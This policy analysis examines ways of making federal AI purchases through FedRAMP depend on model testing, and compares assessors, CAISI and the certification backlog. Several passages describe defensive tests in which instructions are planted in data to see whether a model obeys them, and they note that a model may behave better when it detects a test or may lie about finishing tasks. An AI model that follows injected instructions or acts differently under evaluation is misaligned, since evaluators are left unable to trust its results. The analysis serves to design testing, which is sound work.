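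GovRAMP, a nonprofit that runs a similar program for state and local governments, has planned something close to this design. According to its *AI Security Task Force*, GovRAMP scheduled an early 2026 addendum in which companies report on their own AI. It also planned to treat generative AI as a change that companies must announce, and to mark AI products on its public lists. A self-report would be weaker evidence than an entry an assessor had checked, but it would cost much less.

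The main weakness of disclosure is that a company could comply by reporting that it had run no tests. Companies could also choose tests on which their models did well, just as they could have chosen favorable benchmarks under FedRAMP's 2024 draft. FedRAMP could reduce both problems by asking every company the same questions, such as whether an outside tester had measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. An agency would then notice if one company answered "no" and its competitor answered "yes."

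Timing is harder to fix, because federal employees might already be using a new model when their agency learns that nobody has tested it. FedRAMP could require the entry before the change, but that would bring back some of the delay it has tried to remove.

### A new indicator or an AI class

An indicator would require a company to show test results to obtain and keep its certification. FedRAMP already has indicators in a suitable form, such as one that requires companies to persistently review "the effectiveness of relevant cybersecurity education and training." A hypothetical equivalent for AI might read, "The effectiveness of defenses against instructions hidden in customer data is persistently tested."

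Class C requires two automated methods. The company behind Precis could meet this requirement by giving the model new comments with planted instructions every night, and by running a program that searches the service's logs for signs that the model obeyed such instructions. An assessor would read the code behind both checks at least once a year.

The test would cover a new model from its first night. If the model obeyed the planted comments, the company would have to correct the problem. Since July 2026, FedRAMP has been able to show on the Marketplace that a certified product is "In Remediation" or under a corrective action plan, so agencies would learn of a serious failure well before FedRAMP revoked the certification.

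This is the strictest design FedRAMP could run by itself. It would also repeatedly test the product agencies use, with its filters and instructions in place. But companies would probably leave slow tests by specialists to the annual assessment, and every cloud company that offered the same model would have to commission its own tests.

A special class for AI services could combine several such indicators. FedRAMP can add a class fairly quickly. In August 2026 it asked for comments on cloud services offered by government bodies, and in November it announced a pilot for a new Class G. However, Classes A to D differ in how much evidence a company supplies, while an AI class would depend on the kind of product.

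Putting all of Amazon's government cloud in an AI class would make little sense, because language models are only one part of it, alongside storage and databases. FedRAMP could instead attach testing requirements to individual services within a certification. Since November 10, the Marketplace has shown a description and an availability date for each of these services.

### A separate approval for the model

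A separate model approval would let one test serve several products, much as Precis can already rely on the assessment of the cloud it runs on. The developer would submit each version of the model to a testing office such as CAISI for approval. Any company that offered that version to agencies would cite the approval, and its assessor would only have to confirm that the service was running that version.

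FedRAMP could show these approvals on the Marketplace, where it already lists the outside resources each service uses. A developer that sold its own model would need a different entry, because the model would not be an outside resource.

If a model lacked approval, a service could not offer it but would keep the rest of its certification. FedRAMP would probably be more willing to impose this penalty than to revoke the certification of a cloud that many agencies depend on.

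The same model can behave differently in two clouds, because each adds its own filters and instructions and connects the model to different tools. The testing office could approve a model on the condition that certain safeguards are in place, but an assessor would still have to check that each cloud had them. Developers can also adjust a model without changing its name, so the approval would have to identify the exact weights, perhaps by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the weights do.

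A bigger obstacle is that no office publishes approvals for a certification to cite. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tillipman. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while the government carried out President Trump's executive order. The NSA, which decides which models the order covers, is also secretive. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing program, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

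The public record could state only which version CAISI tested, when it was tested, and whether agencies could use it, while the methods and detailed findings remained confidential.

### RAND's SecureAI Authorization

Mitch and colleagues described in detail how the government could extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Their plan, SecureAI Authorization, is one of three illustrative schemes for making developers more secure. They did not recommend one over the others, because they thought the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers believe AI to be.

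Under the plan, OMB would first supplement M-22-18, its 2022 memorandum on secure software development, with a new memorandum that extends the requirements to developers of advanced models, particularly models that agencies use through FedRAMP-approved clouds. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would then issue a clause requiring every AI system bought under a federal contract to meet the new standards.

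FedRAMP would set up an office called FedRAMP-AI to write the security requirements and check that developers meet them. The office's technical staff would evaluate scans and attack tests and oversee a network of accredited assessors. A steering board of senior technology officials from the Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce departments and other agencies would set policy and approve authorizations. Industry, academic and civil society experts would advise on new threats.

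The requirements would depend on the data a model handled and the harm that could follow if someone tampered with the model during its development. For each tier, RAND used a five-level scale from an earlier report on protecting model weights:

| Tier | Examples of data | RAND security level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel records and financial data | 1 to 3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement data, and security data about critical infrastructure | 4 |
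| High | Secret and Top Secret data | 5 |

The FedRAMP-AI office would choose the tier. The developer would then hire an accredited assessor with expertise in AI security and submit a system security plan. If the office was satisfied, it would authorize the developer for a set period, such as two years. During that time the developer would scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents and undergo periodic audits. It would also need a new assessment after each major model update.

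A developer with a security problem would write a corrective action plan with deadlines. The office could demand an immediate repair, accept a temporary measure or allow more time. If the developer still failed to fix the problem, the office could warn other agencies, order a new assessment, or suspend the authorization so that the developer could take on no new federal work. As a last resort, it could revoke the authorization.

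RAND rated SecureAI "medium" in all three of its categories:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting industry's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards set by Congress | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

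The security rating reflects strict standards for sensitive government work but limited coverage, since developers could avoid the program by not selling to the government. The risk that they would leave also limits how strict the standards could be. RAND rated the burden medium because participation would be voluntary and developers handling less sensitive data would have less to do. It also warned that companies might do only the minimum and that the government might lack the expertise to keep the requirements up to date.

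The ratings are the authors' judgments, based on case studies of seven compliance programs, interviews with experts and a review of earlier research. They are useful for comparing the four approaches but do not predict how many developers would take part.

The plan does not match today's FedRAMP. Under the plan, the FedRAMP-AI office would issue an ATO, but only an agency's own official can do that now. The plan's High tier includes classified data, which FedRAMP certification does not cover. The plan also relies on the written security plans of Rev5, which is being phased out. OMB could adapt the plan to 20x by having the new office issue certifications and accept automated evidence.

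More importantly, SecureAI covers the security of developers and their models, not model testing in general. It is meant to prevent tampering, theft of weights and attempts to manipulate a model. A developer could earn the highest authorization even if its model regularly cited court cases that don't exist.

The plan would still be a useful basis for a testing condition. The requirements would apply even to models that agencies use through another company's cloud. Because the plan already requires a new assessment after a major update, the government could add model tests to that assessment.

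### OpenAI's proposed purchase ban

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the order on advanced AI, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal legislation. It proposed that agencies ban frontier AI systems from government-owned computers and devices unless the systems had been through a "recognized safety evaluation." Agencies would also stop buying products that relied on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive government work. Testers would examine each system as agencies would use it, including its safeguards.

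Separately, OpenAI proposed that CAISI, once it had enough staff and expertise, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Policymakers would also set thresholds for when a later version needed another evaluation.

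In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argued that this evaluation would be closer to advisory than mandatory. Khan was most concerned about the deadline, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. One alternative is to give CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

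Khan thought the purchase ban would be easier to enforce because the government controls what it buys. But nobody has defined what counts as a recognized evaluation, and the ban could limit agencies to buying from a few established developers. OpenAI would probably be one of them, since CAISI and its predecessor have had an agreement to evaluate OpenAI's models since 2024.

The ban would give developers a reason to cooperate with CAISI, because they could lose federal sales if they skipped the evaluation. However, a model would only have to be evaluated, so an agency could still buy a model that did badly. A real testing condition would also have to set a pass mark or require agencies to consider the results.

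OpenAI also did not explain what would happen to federal sales if CAISI missed its deadline. If "without penalty" covered these sales, agencies could buy models before the government finished testing them. If it did not cover them, a developer could lose federal customers because of the government's delay. Agencies could avoid both outcomes by allowing the new model only for low-risk work until CAISI finished testing it.

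### Testing on USAi instead

The government could also leave FedRAMP unchanged and test models on USAi, a platform that GSA launched in August 2025. According to GSA's *AI in action* (2025), agencies can use it to compare different companies' models and track their performance. For example, the Department of Transportation could try several models on old public comments before deciding which to buy.

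CAISI agreed to support this work in March 2026. GSA evaluates the models, while CAISI provides tools, advises on methods, and helps choose benchmarks and interpret the results. The two also planned to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), they would also develop tools for measuring how well a system performs after an agency starts using it.

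CAISI has also worked with private companies on tests for agencies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the AI company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. FedScoop wrote "CAISSI", apparently meaning CAISI.

USAi is a better place than FedRAMP to test accuracy, because agencies can test models on their own documents and decide how many mistakes they can tolerate. This testing also requires no new GSA power over cloud companies. But the March agreement did not make purchases depend on the results, so an agency can buy a model that did badly on USAi or was never on it.

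USAi does not reach every agency either. In June 2026, MeriTalk reported that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. GSA has since started charging for it, according to a September report (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). An official told FedScoop that GSA aimed to handle all acquisition and testing issues for agencies (*What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). Small agencies have the most to gain from that service, but the fee might deter some of them.

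### One model in three services

In a hypothetical example, a developer called Larkspur sells a chatbot to agencies and wins priority for it. FedRAMP certifies the chatbot in January, when it uses Larkspur 1. The company switches the chatbot to Larkspur 2 in March and to Larkspur 3 in June. Two cloud companies, North and South, sell the same models through services that FedRAMP certified years ago. They add each new version on the day Larkspur does.

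Within six months, agencies can use three versions of the model in three services, which makes nine combinations. Larkspur 3 is much better at cyberattacks than Larkspur 1. South's filters are worse than the others at stopping hidden instructions.

The table counts the slow tests that need human specialists. It assumes that each design requires such a test where it can.

| Approach | Specialist tests in six months | What it could miss |
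|---|---|---|
| Priority condition | 1 | Larkspur 2 and 3, and everything particular to North and South |
| Disclosure | As many as Larkspur chooses, including none | Any version that nobody tested, though agencies would know it was untested |
| Indicator | 1 to 3, depending on when each service has its annual assessment | New abilities that appear between assessments |
| Model approval | Up to 3, one for each version | South's weak filters |
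| RAND's SecureAI | None, though major updates trigger security assessments | The model's behavior |
| OpenAI's purchase ban | 3 to 9, if each service counts as a separate system | Versions below the threshold for a new evaluation |
| USAi | As many as GSA chooses | Versions not on USAi, and filters that differ from those on USAi |

The priority condition does worst, because it applies only to the version in use for the shortest time. It never requires a test of Larkspur 3. North and South never have to submit anything, since their services are already certified and don't need priority.

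Under the disclosure rule, all three companies must list Larkspur 3 and state whether anyone has tested it. They can cite the same report, so a single test could inform every agency that uses the model. If Larkspur doesn't commission a test, agencies learn this from the notices, perhaps two weeks after their staff start using the new version.

An indicator that covered hidden instructions would reveal South's weak filters on the first night and would test each new version in each service. But the automated checks would not show that Larkspur 3 had become good at cyberattacks. To find that out at their annual assessments, Larkspur, North and South would each have to pay specialists to test what might be the same model.

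The model approval avoids this repetition because CAISI tests each version once and all three companies cite the result. How well this works depends heavily on the threshold for a retest. If the government exempted versions that seemed only slightly different, CAISI might skip Larkspur 2 and save weeks of work, but the same rule might also lead it to miss Larkspur 3, the most dangerous version. A short preliminary test of every version would be safer than relying on the developer's description of the changes.

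The model approval could also cause delays. Larkspur 2 remains the latest version for only about three months. If CAISI began a six-week test on the day of its release, agencies would have to wait for about half of those three months. CAISI would need access before the release to avoid this.

No single design catches both problems in the example. The cyberattack ability comes from the model and is the same in every service that uses it, so it makes sense to test each version once. The weak filters belong to one service, so that service needs its own test. FedRAMP could combine a model approval covering dangerous abilities with an indicator for hidden instructions, and leave accuracy tests to agencies and USAi.

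The government would have to establish the model approval first, however, which could take years. Disclosure could start much sooner because it needs only a few new fields and a rule requiring companies to fill them in. If FedRAMP designed those fields to identify the exact model version and the tester, the same fields could later hold a reference to CAISI's approval.

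## Who are FedRAMP's assessors, and could they test AI models?

Most designs for a testing condition give some of the work to FedRAMP's accredited assessors, the private security firms that providers hire to check their services. These firms could probably run simple, repeatable tests of AI models soon. They are a poor choice for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or deceive its users, because those tests require other skills and much deeper access to the model.

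### How a firm becomes an assessor

According to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*, FedRAMP relies on private firms so that the supply of assessors can grow with demand. Having providers pay the assessors also saves taxpayers money.

To become a FedRAMP assessor, a firm needs approval from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) and then from FedRAMP itself. A2LA, which also accredits laboratories in other fields such as food testing, checks the firm against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organizations that carry out inspections. The standard covers matters such as impartiality and staff competence. FedRAMP adds further requirements, which A2LA publishes in a document called R311. The firm must spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity program before it can qualify. FedRAMP then reviews A2LA's recommendation and decides whether to recognize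 the firm.

Assessors also take a practical exam. A team has four hours to read a shortened security plan for a simulated cloud and check 20 of its controls for faults.

A2LA requires a team of three for most assessments and two for the simplest. Under FedRAMP's proposed revision of R311, the senior assessor would need five years of experience and two professional certifications. The penetration tester, who tries to break into the service, would need two years and one certification. Junior assessors would need no certification, because firms had complained about the cost of training them. Everyone would train in encryption, secure login, reading system diagrams and interpreting NIST's controls, but none of the listed topics concerned AI models.

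FedRAMP, for its part, complained that assessors kept submitting work with inadequate documentation or with inaccurate or incomplete tests, so packages had to go back several times.

A2LA reviews each assessor every year and reassesses it fully every two years. Under the rules in FedRAMP (2026), an assessor that takes more than 75 days to fix a problem A2LA finds is labeled "In Remediation" on the Marketplace. FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan for poor work, and it removes an assessor's recognition immediately if its accreditation lapses. An assessor that loses recognition twice cannot regain it.

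### What the 2026 rules changed

CR26 made few changes to the requirements for recognition. The main one is that a firm must complete at least two assessments every two years, which will remove inactive firms.

The rules changed the assessments themselves much more. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors no longer recommend for or against certification when a company applies directly to FedRAMP. They also no longer write a separate report. The company puts the assessor's findings in its own record of security decisions, and the assessor checks that the company has not changed their meaning.

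This could make a paid assessor more candid, because the firm no longer has to tell its client that the product failed. FedRAMP asks assessors to describe what worked, what failed and what "remained disputed." The same format would suit AI model tests, where a list of findings is often more useful than a pass or fail. But a busy agency official may miss a serious warning that comes without a recommendation.

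FedRAMP also told assessors to stop enforcing "ghost rules," meaning demands that do not appear in its written requirements. Suppose an assessor reviewing Precis noticed that its summaries left out many objections. The assessor could mention the problem to the company but could not add a test of the summaries to the assessment. So assessors are unlikely to start testing models unless FedRAMP first writes a rule that calls for it.

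### What an assessment costs

*Cloud Security*, a January 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, has the most detailed public figures on what providers spend seeking FedRAMP authorization. Eight providers' estimates of their spending between 2020 and 2022 ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

Only part of that money went to assessors. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered just its assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Four of the eight left out their labor costs, so the totals are not comparable.

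FedRAMP has no better data, although the FedRAMP Authorization Act requires it to review assessment costs regularly. FedRAMP admitted in *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* that it had "no insight into these costs" because providers and assessors negotiate them privately. It proposed that providers report the price and hours of each assessment.

Companies objected that this was proprietary information, and some commenters warned that providers might falsify the figures. FedRAMP dropped the plan in February 2026. Its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) accepted that the requirement was unreasonable and said FedRAMP would rely on the limited information already public. FedRAMP also abandoned a plan to show assessors' prices on the Marketplace, even though agencies had regularly asked for them.

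If FedRAMP added model tests to these private contracts, it would therefore have trouble finding out what the tests cost, and it might not notice if the price was keeping small companies like the maker of Precis out of the federal market.

The Marketplace lists the recognized firms, but a few of them may conduct a large share of the assessments. Schellman (2026), which calls itself the largest, announced in April that it was the first to have assessed 200 services on the Marketplace. That equals roughly a third of the services certified by the middle of 2026, although several firms may have assessed the same service over the years. If a few firms dominate, FedRAMP could train them in model testing fairly quickly but would find it harder to suspend one.

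### Can an assessor be independent of the company that pays it?

A provider chooses its assessor, negotiates the price and can hire a different firm the next year. In 2025, a former GSA official told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that this was like a restaurant hiring its own health inspector.

The best-documented case involves GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. Dudley and Burke reported in March 2026 that Microsoft hired the assessor Coalfire and later replaced it with another, Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer said both firms had privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft to assess the product properly. ProPublica found that both had recommended it anyway.

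The firms had used what the reporters called a back channel. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers confidentially about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. People who had worked with FedRAMP said this revealed security issues the government might otherwise have missed, but acknowledged that it undermined the idea of independent assessment.

FedRAMP placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the firm losing its accreditation, because it thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. Dudley and Burke reported no other penalty for either firm.

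Kratos said it "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft said it had always answered requests from Kratos and FedRAMP and knew of no back channel. GSA said the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems in a formal finding. GSA did not answer questions about the back channel.

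The claim about what the two firms admitted comes from an anonymous former reviewer, and Kratos denies it. But FedRAMP would have had little use for a back channel if it had trusted the official reports to be complete. So the evidence that payment distorted what assessors wrote is fairly strong in this case, though there is less evidence about how often it happens.

GAO found further signs of this problem when it asked 13 providers about their difficulties. Two complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one of them said a strict interpretation could greatly increase its costs. A third provider said it was hard to find an assessor that matched its "priorities and budget." If assessors differ in strictness and providers choose among them, the more lenient firms will tend to win business, even if every assessor is honest.

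CR26 addresses one kind of conflict of interest by barring a firm that has advised a company on a product from assessing that product for the next two years. It also requires assessors to produce findings "not influenced by provider demands." But under the rules, the provider still chooses and pays the assessor.

FedRAMP has become less able to catch a weak assessment. In an article on lessons for buying AI, ProPublica reported that the program was operating with "an absolute minimum of support staff" and that assessors had become more important as a result. A GSA spokesperson replied that FedRAMP had stronger oversight than before.

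FedRAMP could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning assessors while still billing the provider. Providers could then no longer shop for a lenient firm, and taxpayers would still not pay for the work. FedRAMP could also have a second firm repeat a sample of tests. This would work particularly well for automated tests of AI models, because repeating them takes little work.

### The skills and access that model tests require

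A firm that tested the model behind Precis would need different people, equipment and access from one that assessed the service's security:

| | Security assessment | Test for cyberattack ability | Test for deceptive behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the safeguards work? | What could a skilled user get the model to do? | Does the model mislead people, especially when it seems that nobody is checking? |
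| People | Auditors and a penetration tester | Expert hackers, and engineers who know how to get the most out of a model | Researchers who study how models reason and learn |
| Equipment | Scanning tools | Practice networks, software that lets the model act on its own, and a lot of computing time | Simulated workplaces and tools for examining activity inside the model |
| Access | Settings, logs, code and staff | The model with and without its safety filters | The model's written reasoning, and ideally its weights and details of its training |
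| Likely mistake | Overlooking part of the system | Not trying hard enough | Failing to notice that the model recognized the test |

Penetration testers have the most useful experience. They already check whether one customer can reach another customer's data, and many could learn to test Precis with planted comments. The cyberattack test is further from their usual work, because they know how to attack a network themselves but would also need to know how to build the tools and instructions a model could use to attack one.

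Deception is even harder for assessors to deal with. In a security assessment, the people running the system may hide its flaws. The Justice Department has accused a former Accenture employee, who has pleaded not guilty, of telling others to conceal the true state of a cloud platform during demonstrations. An AI model can create a similar problem without its developer's help if it behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test. Interviewing the engineers might not reveal this, because they might not know about it.

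Getting access to the models could be the biggest obstacle. If the former reviewer is right, two assessors struggled to get adequate information from Microsoft even though Microsoft was paying them. A model tester would ask for something much more sensitive, such as a version of the model with its safeguards removed. A testing rule would have to specify the access developers must provide and let testers report a refusal as a finding.

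### Which tests are ready for accreditation?

FedRAMP's current accreditation may be the wrong kind for model tests. It is based on ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspectors, who use professional judgment to decide whether something meets a requirement. A2LA also accredits testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to show that their methods give reliable results. A laboratory's accreditation lists the tests it covers, so FedRAMP could begin with a few model tests and add others as the methods improve.

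FedRAMP's assessors could already check a company's disclosures about its model tests under their existing accreditation, because this requires no expertise in AI.

Tests for hidden instructions are nearly ready. Two laboratories that ran the same planted comments through the same version of Precis should get similar results, and an accrediting body could check that they did. Laboratories could test safety filters in much the same way, by counting how many dangerous requests from a standard set get through. They would have to keep some of the test material secret and replace it regularly, or developers could train their models to pass.

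Accuracy tests are also easy to standardize if the correct answers are known, though agencies would still need tests of their own.

Tests of cyberattack ability are only partly ready. A tester can ask a model to break into a practice network and retrieve a particular file, and a model that succeeds has the ability. Accredited firms could run a standard set of such tasks as a first check, but it would be risky to treat a model's failure as evidence of safety, because a better-equipped tester might have got it to succeed. Private firms would also need clearances to use the classified benchmarks from President Trump's June order.

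There is no comparable standard method for detecting deception. Accrediting firms to test for it now would mostly show that they keep good records, and their methods might still not work.

A2LA's practical exam could be adapted to find out which AI testers are competent. The exam uses a simulated cloud with faults the examiners already know about. For AI, examiners could train a model to misbehave in a particular way, such as lying about whether it had finished a task, and see which teams discovered the problem. A firm that repeatedly missed the planted behavior should not test models for the government.

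### Government testers or private ones

CAISI is the obvious choice for a government tester. Developers do not pay it, so they cannot replace it with a more lenient competitor. It can also work with officials who have classified information about threats.

The Institute for Security and Technology has pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government tester could be faster and more independent than a market of private firms. This is a strong objection to copying FedRAMP's system, which needed private assessors because it had to check hundreds of services.

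The number of developers understates the work, however. If each of the five developers released models as often as Larkspur in the earlier example, a tester would have to test 30 versions a year. The same models also run in many services, each with its own filters. The argument therefore supports government testing of the models much better than government testing of every service that offers them.

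A government tester is financially independent of developers, but it answers to an administration that may want good relations with them. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, and it has been silent since. This shows that a tester can be free of commercial pressure and still be unable to warn agencies in public.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes using federally funded research and development centers. These centers, which include several national laboratories, do long-term research for the government under special contracts. They can handle classified material and companies' secrets, and conflict-of-interest rules limit their commercial work. Some already employ experts in nuclear, biological and cyber threats. They would be a good choice for testing dangerous capabilities if CAISI lacked the staff, but they depend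 on the agencies that fund them, and setting up the work could be slow.

Specialist private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, have more experience than ordinary security firms in testing whether models can act alone or deceive people. But they usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. A developer that disliked their findings could choose not to invite them back, which puts them under much the same pressure as if the developer paid them. The government could largely remove this pressure by choosing the evaluator and requiring the developer to provide access.

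Tillipman proposes using both public and private testers. CAISI would publish a common method, and accredited firms would run many of the tests. A common method would let the government compare firms' results and identify firms that were too lenient. It would also let testing expand faster than CAISI could hire. But providers found FedRAMP's assessors inconsistent even though the assessors work from common requirements. The method would have to be specific enough for two firms to reach the same result, which is realistic when testing for hidden instructions but not yet when testing for deception.

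The best arrangement is probably to divide the work by type of test. CAISI or a federally funded center would test each advanced model for dangerous abilities, with specialist evaluators helping on the tests for deception. Accredited private firms would run the standardized tests on each service. These firms would then add capacity where FedRAMP most needs it, and would not run the tests where a lenient result would be hardest to detect.

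### The auditors promised to the White House

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, though no FedRAMP rule requires it. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that President Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed on September 29, 2026 to voluntary standards that include independent audits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, identified the agreement as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

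The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on the first ones, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

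The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have finished the standards they will be audited against. Those standards will be internal, so six auditors could apply six different standards. The published deadlines also don't specify what qualifications the auditors need or when an audit must be finished.

An audit of this kind might not involve testing a model. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had a safety team, that the team followed its procedures and that a board committee reviewed its work. This would be useful, but an agency still would not know whether the latest model followed instructions hidden in a document.

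The accord also covers different companies than FedRAMP does. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, although many agencies get Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. An auditor at Anthropic might examine how the company tests Claude but would have no obvious reason to check the filters in Amazon's service.

FedRAMP could still use the audits. If it required companies to disclose their model tests, a signer could attach its auditor's report, and an accredited assessor could confirm that the report was genuine and covered the model in use. FedRAMP would first have to decide which auditors to accept. It could start from its rules for assessors, particularly the ban on assessing a product soon after advising on it. But the accord lets companies choose their auditors, so a FedRAMP rule that simply accepted those auditors' reports would repeat the weakness that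 ProPublica found in FedRAMP's own system.

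## What does the backlog predict for a model-testing queue?

If agencies could not use an advanced AI model until CAISI had tested it, how soon they got new models would depend on CAISI's testing speed. FedRAMP was in a similar position in October 2024, when nearly 90 cloud services were waiting for its final review and it planned to finish only 50 in the coming year. It cleared the queue within months, partly by narrowing the review. CAISI would have more trouble doing the same.

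### How the queue grew

For years, FedRAMP received applications faster than it could approve them. It approved fewer than 50 services a year on average over the five years to July 2024, but received 67 packages in fiscal 2023. At those rates, the queue would grow by at least 17 services a year. More than 75 services were waiting by July 2024, and nearly 90 when fiscal 2025 began that October.

Dividing the length of a queue by the yearly output gives a rough waiting time. At 50 approvals a year, a queue of 90 services takes 1.8 years to clear, even if nobody else applies. This fits the one- to two-year waits that FedRAMP reported.

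But other companies did apply. FedRAMP received 69 packages in the first ten months of fiscal 2025, or about 83 a year. If it had approved only the planned 50, about 123 services would have been waiting by the end of the year, and a company that joined the queue then could have expected to wait two and a half years.

An agency had already authorized each of these products and could use it during the wait. The delay mainly affected other agencies, which could not yet rely on a finished FedRAMP package. A ban on untested models would be harsher, because no agency could use any model while the model waited for testing.

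### Four causes of delay

A shortage of sponsors delayed many companies before they reached FedRAMP's queue. In July 2024 the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said that many agencies found it difficult to sponsor even one new service a year and that several sponsored none of the services they used. FedRAMP estimated that a company that found a sponsor would need two to three years for the whole process. The 90 services in the queue therefore did not include demand from companies still without a sponsor.

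This problem continued after the backlog ended. In August 2026, FedRAMP opened two temporary Rev5 routes. One was for services that had lost their sponsors, and the other was for products with an older "FedRAMP Ready" label, which recognized early preparation but was not an approval.

The queue formed because FedRAMP had limited staff and money. According to FedRAMP, the program had about $24 million in fiscal 2024, but a quarter of that came from the American Rescue Plan, a temporary pandemic relief law. That money ran out when the queue was longest. FedRAMP had also put millions of dollars into a government-wide platform for compliance data, which it later thought would probably fail for lack of funds.

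The closure of the Joint Authorization Board made matters worse by removing the other route to approval. FedRAMP wrote that by October 2024 the board had been shut for nearly a year, which suggests it stopped work months before it was formally replaced in May 2024. FedRAMP had to design a new route with less money, while outsiders pressed it to devote all its resources to a few cloud companies that the board had abandoned.

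The fourth cause was a separate queue at the agencies, where companies had to get approval for significant changes to products that FedRAMP had already authorized. A few overburdened agency teams handled many of the requests. The Business Software Alliance said in December 2023 that a request often took four to 12 months.

That queue is the most worrying precedent for AI. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from the earlier example, released a new model about every three months. Agencies would always be at least one version behind if approval took four months, and about four versions behind if it took 12. FedRAMP eventually dealt with the agencies' queue by letting companies announce most changes instead of asking permission, but an office that had to test each model before agencies used it could not do that.

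### How FedRAMP cleared the queue

By December 2024, FedRAMP had decided to put nearly all its staff on the backlog. The FedRAMP Board also let it change the purpose of the final review from trying to eliminate all risk to checking that agencies had the information they needed to decide which risks to accept.

FedRAMP approved 144 services in fiscal 2025, almost three times as many as it had planned. Of these, 131 used Rev5 and 13 used the new 20x path, though FedRAMP's later timeline lists only 12 for 20x. By June 2025, it was finishing reviews within 30 days.

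It did this while losing most of its workforce. In March 2025, MeriTalk reported from unnamed sources that GSA had cut about 80 contractor positions and kept 18 federal employees. FedRAMP puts its workforce before the cuts slightly lower, at 80 people in total. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that the budget had also fallen by half.

| Period | Queue and approvals | Staff and budget |
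|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | More than 75 waiting by July | About $24 million |
| October 2024 | Nearly 90 waiting; 50 approvals planned for the year | About $22 million at first |
| January to March 2025 | Nearly all staff assigned to the queue | From 80 or more people to about 20; budget cut to about $11 million |
| July 2025 | Fewer than 15 waiting; 118 approvals since October | 20 people |
| September 2025 | 144 approvals for the year | 28 people |
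| Fiscal 2026 | Goal of finishing reviews within 30 days | About $10 million; goal of 43 people |

Some of the improvement was real efficiency. FedRAMP canceled nearly all spending except on staff, so people who had worked on other projects could review packages instead.

But staff moves alone probably do not explain the result. FedRAMP approved more than 100 services between February and July 2025, with only about 20 people for much of that time. That is roughly ten approvals per person per year. At that rate, five people could have produced the old total of 50. Each reviewer was therefore getting through far more work than before, unless only about five of the original 80 people had been reviewing packages.

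Automation cannot explain the difference either, because about nine in ten of the approvals were on the old Rev5 path. FedRAMP may have had a head start on some packages that its staff had partly reviewed before December, but the narrower review was probably the biggest reason for the speed.

MeriTalk's sources had expected something like this. They suggested that FedRAMP might leave more of the work to assessors and agencies and simplify its final evaluations, at least for less sensitive products. They also warned that someone in the process would still have to do the work, and that agencies were losing staff too.

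Whether the narrower review made agencies less safe depends on the problems reviewers used to find. Agencies lost little if reviewers mostly returned packages because a date differed between two documents, but if reviewers found security flaws that both the assessor and the sponsor had missed, agencies now have to find those flaws themselves. An agency too busy to sponsor one product a year is unlikely to do that well. Comparing the problems reviewers found before and after December 2024 would help settle this.

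### Has the queue stayed short?

FedRAMP seems to have kept up its pace in fiscal 2026. Its list had just over 350 services at the start of fiscal 2025, and that year's 144 approvals would have brought it to about 500. The email test in July 2026 covered 662 services. If the two counts include the same kinds of services, the list grew by about 160 in less than ten months, despite a six-week government shutdown.

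Most of those approvals probably came through Rev5. FedRAMP did not grant the first approvals in its small second 20x pilot until March 6, 2026.

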